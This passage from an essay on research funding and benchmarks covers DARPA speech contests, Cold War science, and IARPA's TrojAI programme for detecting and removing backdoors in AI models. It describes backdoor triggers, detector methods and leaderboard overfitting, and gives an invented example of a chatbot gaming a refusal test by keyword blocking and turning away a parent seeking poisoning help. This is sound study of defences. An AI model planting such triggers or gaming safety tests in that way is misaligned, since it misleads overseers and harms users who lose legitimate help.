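Koch and Peterson make the most ambitious argument on the other side, that the contests put predictive accuracy (how often a system gives the right answer on new examples) above all other standards. Scientists usually also judge work by whether it is simple, cheap to use and good at explaining things. Once a better score is what counts as progress, the safest career move is to make a small improvement to the leading system. If enough researchers do this, the field ends up with what Koch and Peterson call an "epistemic monoculture", in which one approach dominates. Here that approach is deep learning, which uses neural networks (models made of many simple connected units that learn from data) with many layers. Deep learning has been enormously productive, but the models are hard to explain and need huge amounts of data and electricity.

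Papers on machine learning used to include a "learning curve", which plots a system's accuracy against the number of examples it has learned from. Koch and Peterson say that tables of final scores have largely replaced these curves. Such tables leave out one standard for judging a system, which is how well it learns from little data. Suppose system A gets 80% right after 1,000 examples and 85% after a million, while system B gets 60% and then 90%. A learning curve would show that A is the better choice for anyone with little data, but a table of final scores would show only that B won.

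Koch and Peterson checked their history by estimating how quickly papers on five approaches appeared between 1993 and 2018, using 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences. Work on deep learning took off in 2013. The other approaches stayed roughly level while the field grew, so their share shrank. This is good evidence that the field narrowed, but the timing makes it harder to blame DARPA. Koch and Peterson themselves say that several families of methods flourished for 25 years after the first speech contest. They think peer review and mathematical theory kept other standards alive, and that weak computers stopped any one method from dominating. In their account, the contests prepared the way for a monoculture, but it arrived only when large datasets, faster chips and big technology companies' money came together. The publication data can't be used to test the contests' role, because they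 begin in 1993, when the shift to statistical methods was already under way.

Church admired Wayne's programme but came to worry about its effects. "The literature is turning into a giant leaderboard," he wrote in a 2017 essay, *I did it, I did it, I did it, but...*. Overworked reviewers skipped to the results table and looked for the number in bold. Authors who topped the table no longer had to explain why their systems worked, and if they used neural networks, they might not know. Christopher Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, complained in Nautilus' *Last Words* of "an over-focus on numbers" at ACL conferences and wanted more effort to go into problems and approaches.

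Church's best example is a paper on PageRank, the method of ranking web pages on which Google was built. SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, rejected it, and prominent members of that community later defended the decision, saying the paper's evaluation was inadequate. By 2017 the paper had about 10,000 citations. The rejection was a striking mistake, but DARPA was not responsible for it, since researchers in information retrieval had been running shared tests since the 1960s. Any field that insists on scores can make this kind of mistake, regardless of who funds it.

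Jack Godfrey, who collected a well-known set of telephone conversations for speech research, noticed a large gap between systems' performance in academic contests and on the sponsors' real tasks. Church and Hestness call this "Godfrey's gap" and attribute much of it to the assumption that the test data will resemble the training data. Real users talk about events that happened after the system was trained, and they invent new ways of saying things. So even a sponsor who cared only about its own needs could end up with systems that did not meet them. Funders responded with tests on unfamiliar subjects and on "surprise" languages, which suggests that they were willing to change a benchmark when it did not serve their needs.

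Lotfi and colleagues make the newest version of the case against benchmarks. They borrow the idea of exaptation from biology, where a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another, as when jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. Research ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. They argue that some of these ideas are lost when publication depends on a single rule. They think the danger is greater for AI safety than it was for speech recognition, because a transcript has a right answer, while people still disagree about what it means for a system to be safe or aligned.

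Nobody can count the ideas that died, and Lotfi and colleagues accept that every example they give eventually succeeded. They reply to this objection that we protect endangered species without knowing which of them will prove useful. That is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that anything was lost. Some of their examples also weaken their case. The attention mechanism, which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input, came out of machine translation, which by then was among the most heavily scored parts of the field. A leading conference also accepted the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce convincing images while another tries to detect them, although the paper did not claim better results than existing methods.

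### Would the statistical turn have happened anyway?

Freiesleben and Zezulka say that DARPA had the authority and the money to make contests the norm in AI, and that this helped move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning. Several other factors may also have contributed to that shift.

IBM is the most serious counterexample to the claim that DARPA's contests brought statistics back to language research. Fred Jelinek's speech group was working at IBM long before the first contest, and IBM researchers introduced statistical machine translation in 1990. Church and Hestness name IBM's speech group and AT&T's Bell Laboratories as the leaders of the return to statistics. Church's explanation for the return has little to do with sponsors. In his account, the field had been "banging its head" on problems that were too hard, more and more text was available in digital form, and it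 seemed better to do something simple with it than nothing at all.

More powerful computers and more digital data also mattered. Hidden Markov models, which BBN used, had been around since the 1960s, but BBN's John Makhoul told Koch and Peterson that computers had been too weak and digital data too scarce to train them properly. If DARPA had held its contest in 1977, rule-based systems might well have won.

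But computing was getting cheaper for everybody, so it can't explain why speech researchers were comparing scores by 1990 when researchers working on text generation were not. The contests are one possible reason. Another is that speech is easier to score, since a recording has roughly one correct transcript, while there are many good ways to write a paragraph. Both probably played a part, and separating their effects would require studying a field with easy scoring and no contests.

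Computer hardware comes close to being such a field. In the late 1980s, buyers had to choose among about a dozen makers, each of which published whatever figures suited it. In 1988 a group that included the engineer John Mashey set up SPEC, a collection of standard programs for comparing computers. Vendors ran every program and reported the average speed-up over a reference machine, along with the separate results. Church and Hestness describe SPEC as a response to buyers' confusion, and their account does not mention defence funding. This example suggests that language research might also have adopted benchmarks once there were enough products for customers to compare.

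Demand from industry is a weaker explanation for the turn to statistical methods, because most of it came later. Anderson and colleagues link the second rise in retention, from 2002, to growing interest from companies as well as to government money, but the field was already statistical by then. Commercial demand may explain why the new methods stayed in use.

I think language research would have turned to statistics without DARPA, though probably somewhat later. The contests made more difference to how researchers shared their work. Church remembers a talk by someone from an industrial laboratory who reported excellent results but, on his employer's orders, refused to say how he got them. There might have been much more of this secrecy if IBM and AT&T had led the shift to statistics on their own. DARPA's workshops discouraged it by requiring teams to explain their methods.

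### Were neural networks held back?

Neural networks are a natural test of whether contests hold back good ideas, because they went out of fashion in the late 1990s and are now used for almost everything in the field. Some researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed thought that funders' impatience for good scores had set neural networks back until 2011. Lotfi and colleagues similarly note that around 2000, neural networks did worse on benchmarks than support vector machines, which sort examples into classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. It was reasonable at the time for researchers to follow these scores, though they turned out to be misleading.

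In machine translation, researchers had described neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Neural systems had to beat programs that large teams had spent years tuning, on metrics and software developed around the older method. Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmarks may have delayed neural translation, but did not prevent it and eventually confirmed that it worked.

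Although Koch and Peterson criticise the monoculture, they mostly blame the technology, rather than benchmarks, for the delay. Training a neural network took a lot of trial and error, with no guarantee of finding a good solution. It was slow on ordinary processors, and building special chips was too expensive. That changed after 2007, when researchers showed that graphics chips made for video games could greatly speed up training. Church and Liberman add that the rival statistical methods were easier to analyse mathematically, which made them attractive for reasons besides their scores. They also quote Yann LeCun, one of the few who kept working on neural networks throughout, as saying that people find ways to dismiss good ideas when hardware is slow and software is hard to get.

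Neural networks had also been through an earlier slump unrelated to contests. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple networks, and interest collapsed for more than a decade. Funders at the time were willing to wait for results, but a few influential people could set an idea back as much as a bad score could.

A contest also brought neural networks back. In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in image recognition by a wide margin. Its design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it ran on graphics chips and had 60 million adjustable numbers, where the older one had about 10,000. The win made the case for neural networks without anyone having to be persuaded of the theory. Some researchers told Church and Liberman privately that the field had been slow to appreciate neural networks because it had no way to check whether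 they were a good idea. Church and Liberman themselves think that shared benchmarks have been good for neural networks.

Neural networks probably were worse in 2000, as the contest results suggested, given the computers and data available then. The mistake would have been to assume they would stay worse and stop funding them. Rejected grant proposals from those years would be better evidence of whether DARPA made that mistake than any leaderboard.

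## When does a sponsor's influence count as distortion?

Every funder steers research, because money spent on one project is not available for another. To call that influence a distortion, we need some idea of what researchers would have done without it. Historians of science have argued about this since the 1980s, mainly over how military money affected American physics.

### The argument over physics

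Paul Forman, a historian of physics, started the argument in 1987 with his article *Behind Quantum Electronics*. Kaiser (2020) reviews Forman's figures in a lecture at MIT. US spending on basic research in physics grew 25-fold in 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies provided 96% of the money in 1949 and 98% in 1954, although the civilian National Science Foundation had opened between those years. These percentages include the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body responsible for nuclear weapons, so the Defense Department's own share was smaller.

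Forman thought defence funding had changed the physics. As Jouvenet (2022) summarises his view in *L'océan sous surveillance*, physicists had turned from understanding the laws of nature to producing technical feats and gadgets. They believed they were still choosing their own problems, but Forman called this "the illusion of autonomy".

Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*, which describes a field that flourished and became more varied under defence patronage. Particle physics grew, and so did subjects of direct military use, such as microelectronics. Kevles also objected to the idea of distortion itself. He argued that physics has no natural course for money to divert it from, so there is no undistorted version to compare it with.

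Stanford's particle accelerators fit Kevles's account well. According to Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, the Office of Naval Research sponsored four of them, and Robert Hofstadter used one for the electron-scattering work that won him a Nobel Prize. In 1957 Stanford's physicists proposed a two-mile-long machine costing $78 million, which they justified mainly by its value to high-energy physics. They were willing to take the money from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission or the National Science Foundation. Privately they preferred the Office of Naval Research, because it interfered less with universities than the Atomic Energy Commission did.

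Even a sponsor that leaves scientists alone can decide which areas of physics grow. Physics Today's *cold war science* reports the historian Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light interacts with matter, grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. If he is right, a military need created a whole branch of physics. That is strong evidence that the sponsor steered research, but it is hard to see what question physicists answered worse as a result.

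Civilian funding also served political aims. Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, agrees with Forman that military funding had pervasive and harmful effects on research. But she thinks that historians who only "follow the money" leave out too much, and that blaming the military makes the rest of American science look innocent. US leaders also paid for "pure" science to win the Cold War. When President Eisenhower asked Congress for $100 million for the Stanford accelerator in 1959, he meant to show American determination after Sputnik. Comparing military and civilian physics would therefore mean comparing two kinds of influence.

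Kevles is right that a field has no natural course, but we can still compare two courses it could have taken. To show distortion, a critic needs to name an alternative that was available at the time and explain which important questions it would have answered better. Forman's budget figures can't do this, but the history of oceanography comes closer, because scientists proposed alternatives and the Navy turned some of them down.

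### What the Navy didn't want to know

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, describes how Navy funding shaped oceanography in her 2021 book *Science on a Mission*. According to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, the Office of Naval Research was the only patron of oceanography in the United States for several decades. Because of its submarines, the Navy wanted to know how sound travels underwater, which depends on the water's temperature and saltiness. Scientists learned a great deal about currents, temperature layers and the sea floor, but much less about marine life.

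In 1965 an American oceanographer proposed using Alvin, the Navy's deep-sea submersible, to look for giant squid in their natural habitat. The Navy refused. A Japanese team reported the first such sighting in 2005. Oreskes has a more serious example. According to Jouvenet, she found that oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. Some wanted to, but the military agenda left no room for it.

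Oceanography's neglect of marine biology became a problem when Navy money fell away towards the end of the Cold War. Oceanographers proposed to track global warming by sending loud pulses of sound across the ocean and timing them, since the speed of sound in water changes with temperature. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales and other mammals. The oceanographers had no good answer, because few of them knew much marine biology. In *Science on a Mission*, their review of the book, Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that the Navy's priorities had also discouraged research into how its own technology affected sea life.

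This is better evidence of distortion than anything in the physics debate, partly because some scientists complained at the time. Staff at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution rebelled against the Navy's influence, which they thought was pulling the institution away from basic science. Jouvenet is a little uneasy that Oreskes draws such large conclusions from so few research centres, but the three she studied were the only ones in the country at the start of the period she covers.

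A bigger difficulty is deciding what to compare the Navy's programme with. Before the war, American oceanography was a small, poor field that mostly stayed in shallow coastal water. If the Navy had never paid for it, there might have been no ships or instruments for studying the climate. Climate research lost out if the alternative was someone spending the same money more broadly, but perhaps not if nobody would have spent it. Oceanography in other countries might help show which comparison is fairer, but the book is almost entirely about the United States.

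Oreskes also gives a reason to be careful with interviews. Researchers who say that a sponsor never influenced them may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. Oceanographers used to joke that they painted their projects blue, meaning that they invented a naval purpose to get the money. She thinks they later played down a naval purpose that had been real. The Navy wanted Alvin for rescue and salvage, and scientists showed little interest in it during its first three years of military missions, but the usual story is that scientists wanted it to search for hot springs on the ocean floor.

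### Who steers whom?

In AI, researchers may also influence the military. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 Defense Department calls for research proposals, dating from 2007 to 2023. They used search software and a topic model to find calls worth reading closely, including three long-running series on basic research and a selection of DARPA's calls on AI.

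Many of the calls steer research towards defence needs. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, is for "blue sky" research but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine devices to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years the purpose of such devices was to connect soldiers with AI systems.

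But the agencies also followed academic fashion. New techniques tended to appear in the calls soon after they became prominent in universities. A revised call for social science research replaced "belief formation" with "belief propagation", apparently because that was the name of a popular algorithm. The department was slow to accept deep learning, though. In calls from 2017 and 2018, it complained of the method's "crippling fragility", and in several it told applicants not to use it. Deep learning spread anyway, so the department can't have been setting the direction of the whole field in those years.

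Widder and colleagues call this relationship "mutual enlistment", because the military and researchers each recruit the other to their own aims. If they are right, a resemblance between academic papers and the sponsor's funding calls isn't enough to show distortion, since the sponsor may have got its ideas from the academics.

Solicitations show what an agency hoped to fund, but not who applied, who won, what the winners did with the money or what they would have done without it. A researcher might describe a military use in the proposal and then carry on as before, much as ARPA's grantees did in the 1960s. Widder and colleagues call their reading indicative and say that a study of the contracts awarded would deepen it. They are open critics of military research, though one of them receives some military funding. Their examples show that steering happens in both directions, but don't establish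 how often it happens or which direction is stronger.

### Effort follows the score

A sponsor can change a field without anyone behaving badly. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how to pay someone who has several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. Large rewards for the measured duties draw effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, may get better scores but less of what the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer who cares about all the duties may do better by paying a flat salary.

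Here is an invented example from research. Suppose a group of researchers has *T* = 100 months of work to divide between two safety tests. Test A measures whether AI systems can break into computer networks, and a sponsor scores the results. Test B measures whether they manipulate lonely users, and nobody scores it. The researchers spend *a* months on A and *b* months on B, and choose the split that makes this as large as possible:

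*w*√*a* + √*b*

The square roots mean that the first months of work on a test achieve more than later ones. The weight *w* is how much the researchers gain from progress on A compared with the same progress on B. One more month on A is worth about *w*/(2√*a*) to them, and one more month on B is worth about 1/(2√*b*). At the best split these two amounts are equal, since otherwise it would pay to move a month from one test to the other. It follows that *a* = *w*²*b*, and therefore that

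*b* = *T*/(1 + *w*²)

Without a sponsor, *w* = 1 and each test gets 50 months. If the sponsor's rewards raise *w* to 3, test A gets 90 months and test B gets 10. A gets nine times as much effort as B because the weight is squared.

Sponsors usually bring new money too. Suppose this one also doubles the total to 200 months. B still gets only 20 months, down from 50 before the sponsor arrived, and it doesn't get back to 50 until the total reaches 500. The last column of the table shows the combined progress on both tests if society values them equally (√*a* + √*b*).

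| Situation | Total months | Test A | Test B | Combined progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | 100 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Sponsor favours A (*w* = 3) | 100 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| Sponsor favours A and doubles the total | 200 | 180 | 20 | 17.9 |
| Same doubled total, no favourite | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20.0 |
| Sponsor favours A, total grows fivefold | 500 | 450 | 50 | 28.3 |

The sponsor who doubled total funding left research on B clearly worse off. Combined progress rose from 14.1 to 17.9, but it would have reached 20.0 if the same money had come without favouring A. Whether the sponsor did harm overall also depends on how much B matters. If progress on B is worth more than about 2.4 times as much to society as progress on A, the field was more useful before the sponsor came, even though it is now twice the size.

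By the same calculation, Forman and Kevles could both have been right. If the total had grown 25-fold, as the physics budget did, and *w* was 3, the unfavoured subjects would have fallen from half of the field to a tenth, which is the kind of change that worried Forman. But they would also have had 250 months instead of 50, so a physicist working on them would have seen the growth that Kevles describes. They would have shrunk only if *w* was above 7. Budgets are not months of work, and nobody has measured *w* for physics, so this shows only that the two accounts are compatible.

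The model assumes that work on one test doesn't help with the other. But a team that builds good software for test A may be able to use it for test B, in which case the sponsor's money helps with B too. The model also assumes that researchers can switch subjects freely, which they can't.

### Picking scientists who already fit

The economist Kyle Myers estimated the cost of getting scientists to change research topics in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). He looked at how medical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants on topics it had chosen. Even a small change in direction took a substantial amount of money. But he also found that these grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

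A sponsor may find it easier to look for scientists who already do what it wants than to change what scientists do. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), used the history of heart drugs and a mathematical model to show how this can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Scientists start out with different methods, some of which tend to give results that a company likes. The company funds the scientists who use those methods, and they publish more, so they win more jobs and train more students.

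The effect can build up quickly. Suppose 50 researchers use method X, which suits the sponsor, and 50 use method Y, and only those using X get grants. Each researcher with a grant trains two successors, each researcher without one trains a single successor, and successors keep their teacher's method. After three generations, 400 researchers use X and 50 use Y. Method X has grown from half of the field to 89%, though nobody has changed their mind or written anything they don't believe.

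So asking whether researchers are honest won't detect this kind of influence, and independent money won't necessarily correct it. Holman and Bruner found that an independent funder that rewards the scientists with the best records may make the problem worse, because the company's grants helped to produce those records. The funder would have to deliberately support other methods.

Benchmarks can also influence who does the research, even when no sponsor favours a particular method. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmark contests in machine learning favour groups with a lot of computing power and engineering staff. They note that NeurIPS, now one of the field's main conferences, began as a meeting place for neuroscientists, cognitive scientists, physicists and computer scientists, and that this mixture has mostly moved to the edges of the conference. Contests are unlikely to be the only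 reason, because large models give well-funded groups an advantage outside contests too.

### When the score stops tracking the aim

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to any measure that becomes less informative once it is a target.

Suppose a test counts how many of 200 harmful requests a chatbot refuses. Before anyone is paid for a high score, the chatbots that refuse most are probably the ones best at recognising harm. Then a sponsor offers a grant for reaching 95%. A team whose chatbot refuses 70% reaches the target by blocking every message that contains certain words, such as "poison". The score rises by 25 points, but the chatbot is no better at recognising harm. It now turns away a parent whose child has swallowed washing-up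 liquid, and it still helps an attacker who avoids the blocked words.

This is a different problem from neglect. In the earlier example, work on hacking crowded out work on manipulation, but the hacking test might still have been good. Here, the sponsor doesn't get what it paid for, so it has a reason to fix the test if it notices. A sponsor whose test works well has less reason to worry about the subjects it left out.

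### What the programme leaves behind

Data, instruments and trained people usually outlast the programme that paid for them. A new test might take a year to write and check, while an old one is ready to use and has published results to compare against. A doctoral student with three years to finish will often choose the old one, so a sponsor's choices can shape research after the sponsor has lost interest.

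A sponsor's influence can work out well for science. The Navy paid for Alvin as a salvage vehicle, but it became one of science's most productive instruments. In January 1966 it became useful for recovering a hydrogen bomb that the Air Force had accidentally dropped in the Mediterranean. Scientists eventually took it down to a ridge on the floor of the Atlantic, where they found volcanic debris and landslides instead of the quiet, lifeless plain many had expected. The discovery of hot springs on the sea floor, and of the life around them, followed.

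Tools left over from sponsored work suit some questions better than others. Oceanographers hoped to reuse the Navy's listening equipment to measure the ocean's temperature, but they had no similar equipment for counting whales. AI safety researchers could easily end up with plenty of ready-made tests for the risks that once had a sponsor and none for the others.

### Four signs to look for

We can't observe how safety evaluation would have developed without the sponsor, so to detect distortion we have to look for the traces these mechanisms would leave. Four traces are worth looking for, though each can also have an innocent cause.

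The first is that researchers take up and drop topics as funding comes and goes. Research on the language problems in DARPA's contests largely stopped when the contests did, and Kaiser shows that the number of new physics doctorates in the US, which had grown twice as fast as in other fields, later fell more sharply than in any of them. But researchers may also leave a topic because they have solved it, and a funder may enter a field because it was already growing. We need to check whether the money came before the papers and whether the problem was still unsolved when people left. If they dropped a serious problem before solving it and no other funder took it up, the sponsor's priorities probably determined what the field studied.

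Second, serious risks may go untested because they have no sponsor. To find these, we need a list of risks written by someone other than the sponsor, since a sponsor's own list will match what it pays for. A risk may still be untested for ordinary reasons, such as being very hard to test or being another agency's responsibility. The best evidence would be a workable proposal on an important subject that the sponsor turned down because it didn't fit its mission. The giant squid proposal was workable and was turned down for this reason, but its subject wasn't important. Such evidence is hard to find because agencies rarely publish the proposals they reject. An untested risk is also stronger evidence of distortion when the sponsor dominates its field, as the Navy did, than when it is one of many.

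Gains on the sponsor's metric may also fail to carry over to other tests of the same thing. Hidden test data can't rule this out, because it usually comes from the same source as the training data. The simplest check is a second test written by different people. If a system's score rises from 60 to 90 on the sponsor's test but only from 60 to 65 on the second, most of the gain was probably specific to the sponsor's test. This happens with benchmarks whoever funds them, so it is evidence of the sponsor's influence only if the gap between the two tests is bigger for teams the sponsor funds than for other teams.

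The last sign is that unwelcome results stay unpublished, as Watkins and Ohnesorge say often happens with drug trials. Ordinary secrecy is different, though easily confused with this. The Navy classified detailed maps of the sea floor in the 1950s and 1960s, and Oreskes thinks this delayed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust is made of moving plates. Some oceanographers got round the rules by publishing blurred versions of the data. The secrecy did real damage, but the Navy was hiding the maps from the Soviet Union, not trying to suppress the theory.

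To tell distortion from other kinds of influence, we would need to know how many tests a sponsor ran and how they came out. Suppose an agency runs 40 safety tests, and the AI systems pass 20 and fail 20. If it publishes ten of each, the public learns less than it could but still gets the right impression of how safe the systems are. If it publishes 18 passes and 6 failures, readers will think the systems pass three-quarters of the time.

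## What happened when an intelligence agency ran a leaderboard on an AI safety problem?

In May 2019 IARPA and the US Army Research Office asked researchers to build software that could inspect an AI model and estimate the chance that it had a backdoor. The resulting programme, TrojAI, is the closest modern equivalent of DARPA's speech contests. An intelligence agency chose the problem and paid the main teams, NIST scored their software on hidden test data, and a public leaderboard showed the results.

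The agencies planned TrojAI as a two-year effort. It started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. The funded teams, led by Arm, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute, finished at the end of 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives the fullest account. Reese managed TrojAI for IARPA and the funded teams wrote much of the text, so its praise for the programme deserves some caution, but the report is frank about what went wrong.

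### A buyer's problem

Suppose a self-driving car recognises stop signs perfectly, except that it reads any with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit. The sticky note is the trigger, and ordinary testing will probably miss the fault because few stop signs have one. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives a military example, in which an AI system that tells soldiers from civilians treats anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

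A developer can guard against this by checking the training data, an operator by watching for suspicious inputs while the system is running, and a buyer by examining the finished model. TrojAI's sponsors wanted a way to examine the finished model. According to the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), modern training data is too vast to clean, and users often get their models from vendors or public collections that may be careless or malicious. Those users usually can't get the training data.

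The sponsors excluded any method that inspected a model's training data or training records, checked the model against a trusted copy, or had a person make the final judgement. Teams were not allowed to invent new attacks, but they might have to detect attacks that others published.

These rules make sense for an agency that acquires models from others. A company that trains its own models could inspect the training data and might prefer tools for that. So the research question depended largely on the sponsors' place in the supply chain.

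### How a round worked

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own kind of model. A typical round went like this:

1. NIST and its partners train a set of models, about half of them with backdoors, and divide them into three groups. They publish the training group with the answers and keep the test and holdout groups secret.
2. Each team builds a detector and packs it, with all the software it needs, into a single file for NIST.
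3. NIST runs the detector on a machine with no network connection. The detector examines one hidden model at a time and gives a probability that it has a backdoor.
4. NIST compares these probabilities with the answers and posts the score on the leaderboard. The team can try again about 12 hours later.
5. NIST runs promising detectors on the holdout group, to see whether a team has done well on the test group only by making many attempts.

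The speech teams had run their own systems on the test data, but TrojAI's teams could not. Reese and colleagues explain that they kept the test models hidden because people could have studied them by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that worked automatically. The drawback was that experimental software, which normally has its author nearby to fix it, had to run unattended on somebody else's machine.

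The testers built 19,264 models in total, in 27 sets. They began with image classifiers and moved on to models that classify the sentiment of a text, find objects in pictures, play simple games or identify malicious software. They added large language models in 2024. The public training group shrank from 1,000 models in June 2020 to as few as two in a late round, because the testers wanted detectors that did not need many examples.

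The Army Research Office told applicants that the funded teams would work as one group, with weekly meetings and public code. But the leaderboard still ranked them, and it was open to outsiders. ExecutiveGov's *NIST IARPA Host Challenge to Detect Trojan Attacks Against AI Systems* (2023) described the contest as open to anyone who could build a detector.

### Reading a score

The original metric was cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. If a detector gives a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor, its penalty is −ln(*p*) when the model has one and −ln(1 − *p*) when it does not. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. The pass mark in the early rounds was half of that, which a detector would reach by always giving the right answer a probability of about 71%.

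In the December 2022 round, on models that spot malicious PDF files, one team submitted a detector that gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92. It had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147. That is the score it would get if half of the 120 test models had backdoors and it gave 0.92 to all 60 of those and, by mistake, to 5 of the clean ones:

(60 × 0.083 + 5 × 2.526 + 55 × 0) / 120 = 0.147

The five false alarms account for more than 70% of the total penalty. If the detector had answered 0.999 instead of 0.92, it would have flagged the same models, but its score would have been 0.288, almost twice as bad.

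The same team also submitted a detector that was better at telling backdoored models from clean ones. The leaderboard measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The second detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.992, against 0.958 for the one with two answers, but its cross-entropy was worse, at 0.244.

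In the September 2022 round, another team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over 14 more submissions, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. Reese and colleagues think the team had moved from finding backdoors to adjusting its detector's confidence. The sponsors had good reason to pick cross-entropy, because in theory a detector scores best by reporting its true probability estimate, which is also useful to a buyer. But the teams spent a lot of time getting these probabilities right, and the programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main metric for detection.

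### What the detectors could do

The teams settled on two families of method. Weight analysis looks for odd patterns in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and usually needs a collection of clean and backdoored examples to learn from. Trigger inversion uses the model's behaviour to reconstruct an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes much more computing, but it gives the buyer some evidence, and Reese and colleagues judge it the more successful family overall.

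The table compares the best trigger inversion result in five rounds with a simple form of weight analysis, which uses a weighted sum of a model's weights to classify it as clean or backdoored. The scores are ROC-AUC.

| Round | What the models did | Trigger inversion | Simple weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | found objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | recognised images | 0.86 | 0.99 |
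| February 2023 | found objects in images | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| July 2023 | played a simple game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | played a varied version of the game | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Weight analysis scored 0.96 on one set of object-detection models but was close to guessing on another set six months later, so a good score did not carry over reliably even to the same kind of task. Moving to a different kind of AI was harder still. The general idea behind a detector might work for both images and text, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. Trigger inversion also had bad rounds, including a ROC-AUC of 0.71 on models that monitor network traffic.

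False alarms were a problem throughout. A clean model may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating grass with cows, and then behave as if it had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these faults "natural trojans". An attacker could exploit some of them, so a detector that flags one may have found a real safety problem, even though the leaderboard counts it as a mistake.

Different teams' detectors tended to make different mistakes. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory combined the best detectors from several teams and beat the best single entry in ten of the first eleven rounds, counting a trial round. In one of those ten, the cross-entropy fell from 0.252 to 0.134. The combination learned from some of the test answers, so the true gain was probably smaller. The result is still a good reason for a sponsor to fund several approaches instead of only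 the winner.

Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. Fidelity, the metric for removal, is the share of the backdoor's success that a method eliminates multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary accuracy that it keeps. Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time before treatment and 36% afterwards, while accuracy drops from 80% to 76%. The method has eliminated 60% of the backdoor's success and kept 95% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

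In the round on removing backdoors from language models, the best entry scored 0.52 for fidelity, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on the models it had treated. Even that score overstates the entry's success, because the test set included clean models, on which a method automatically gets full marks for eliminating the backdoor. The leaderboard averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43.

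### Did the teams fit the rounds?

A team can overfit by building a detector that memorises the public training models, by learning about the hidden test models through repeated attempts, or by building a detector that works in one round and fails in the next.

Memorising the training models was common. In the February 2021 image round, one team made three early submissions that did very well on the training models and badly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed.

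There was little sign that anyone had learned the hidden test. In that round, NIST's testers found that the detectors they examined did about as well on the holdout models, which nobody had been able to practise on, as on the test models. The evidence from the first round is weaker. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five entries that had passed on the test models. Only three of them, from two teams, passed again on the holdout models. NIST announced that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test. That may well be right, because the other two entries missed the pass mark by less than their margin of error. But with only 100 holdout models, NIST could not have ruled out a fair amount of overfitting.

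Detectors became specialised to their own rounds. The testers took detectors from three image rounds and ran each on the other two rounds' models. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round, though even its last ones did only reasonably well on the December models. NIST warns on its *Results* page that a score applies only to the particular set of models tested and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

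The researchers who developed the simple weight analysis also tested it on the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest with its own models. Even after they retrained it on those models, it scored only 0.54 and 0.44 on two of the four tasks. This seems to be because many TrojAI models had started from the same public models, so their weights lined up and were easy to compare, while the Challenge's models had started from random weights. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised the two scores to 0.87 and 0.90 but lowered the method's scores on TrojAI's September 2022 models.

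So the method had relied on a feature of the sponsor's data, which its developers discovered only when they looked beyond that data. This is weak evidence of the sponsor's influence, because many real models start from public ones, and methods developed without IARPA's money may have had the same problem.

The pass mark may have given teams some of the freedom that critics of the speech contests had wanted. The testers noticed that once a team had passed a round, it often submitted much riskier ideas, many of which scored badly. A contest where only first place counted might have discouraged this.

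### Perfect scores on language models

TrojAI could not work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. These models are hard to inspect because they are big and a trigger could be any of an enormous number of phrases, or even a topic.

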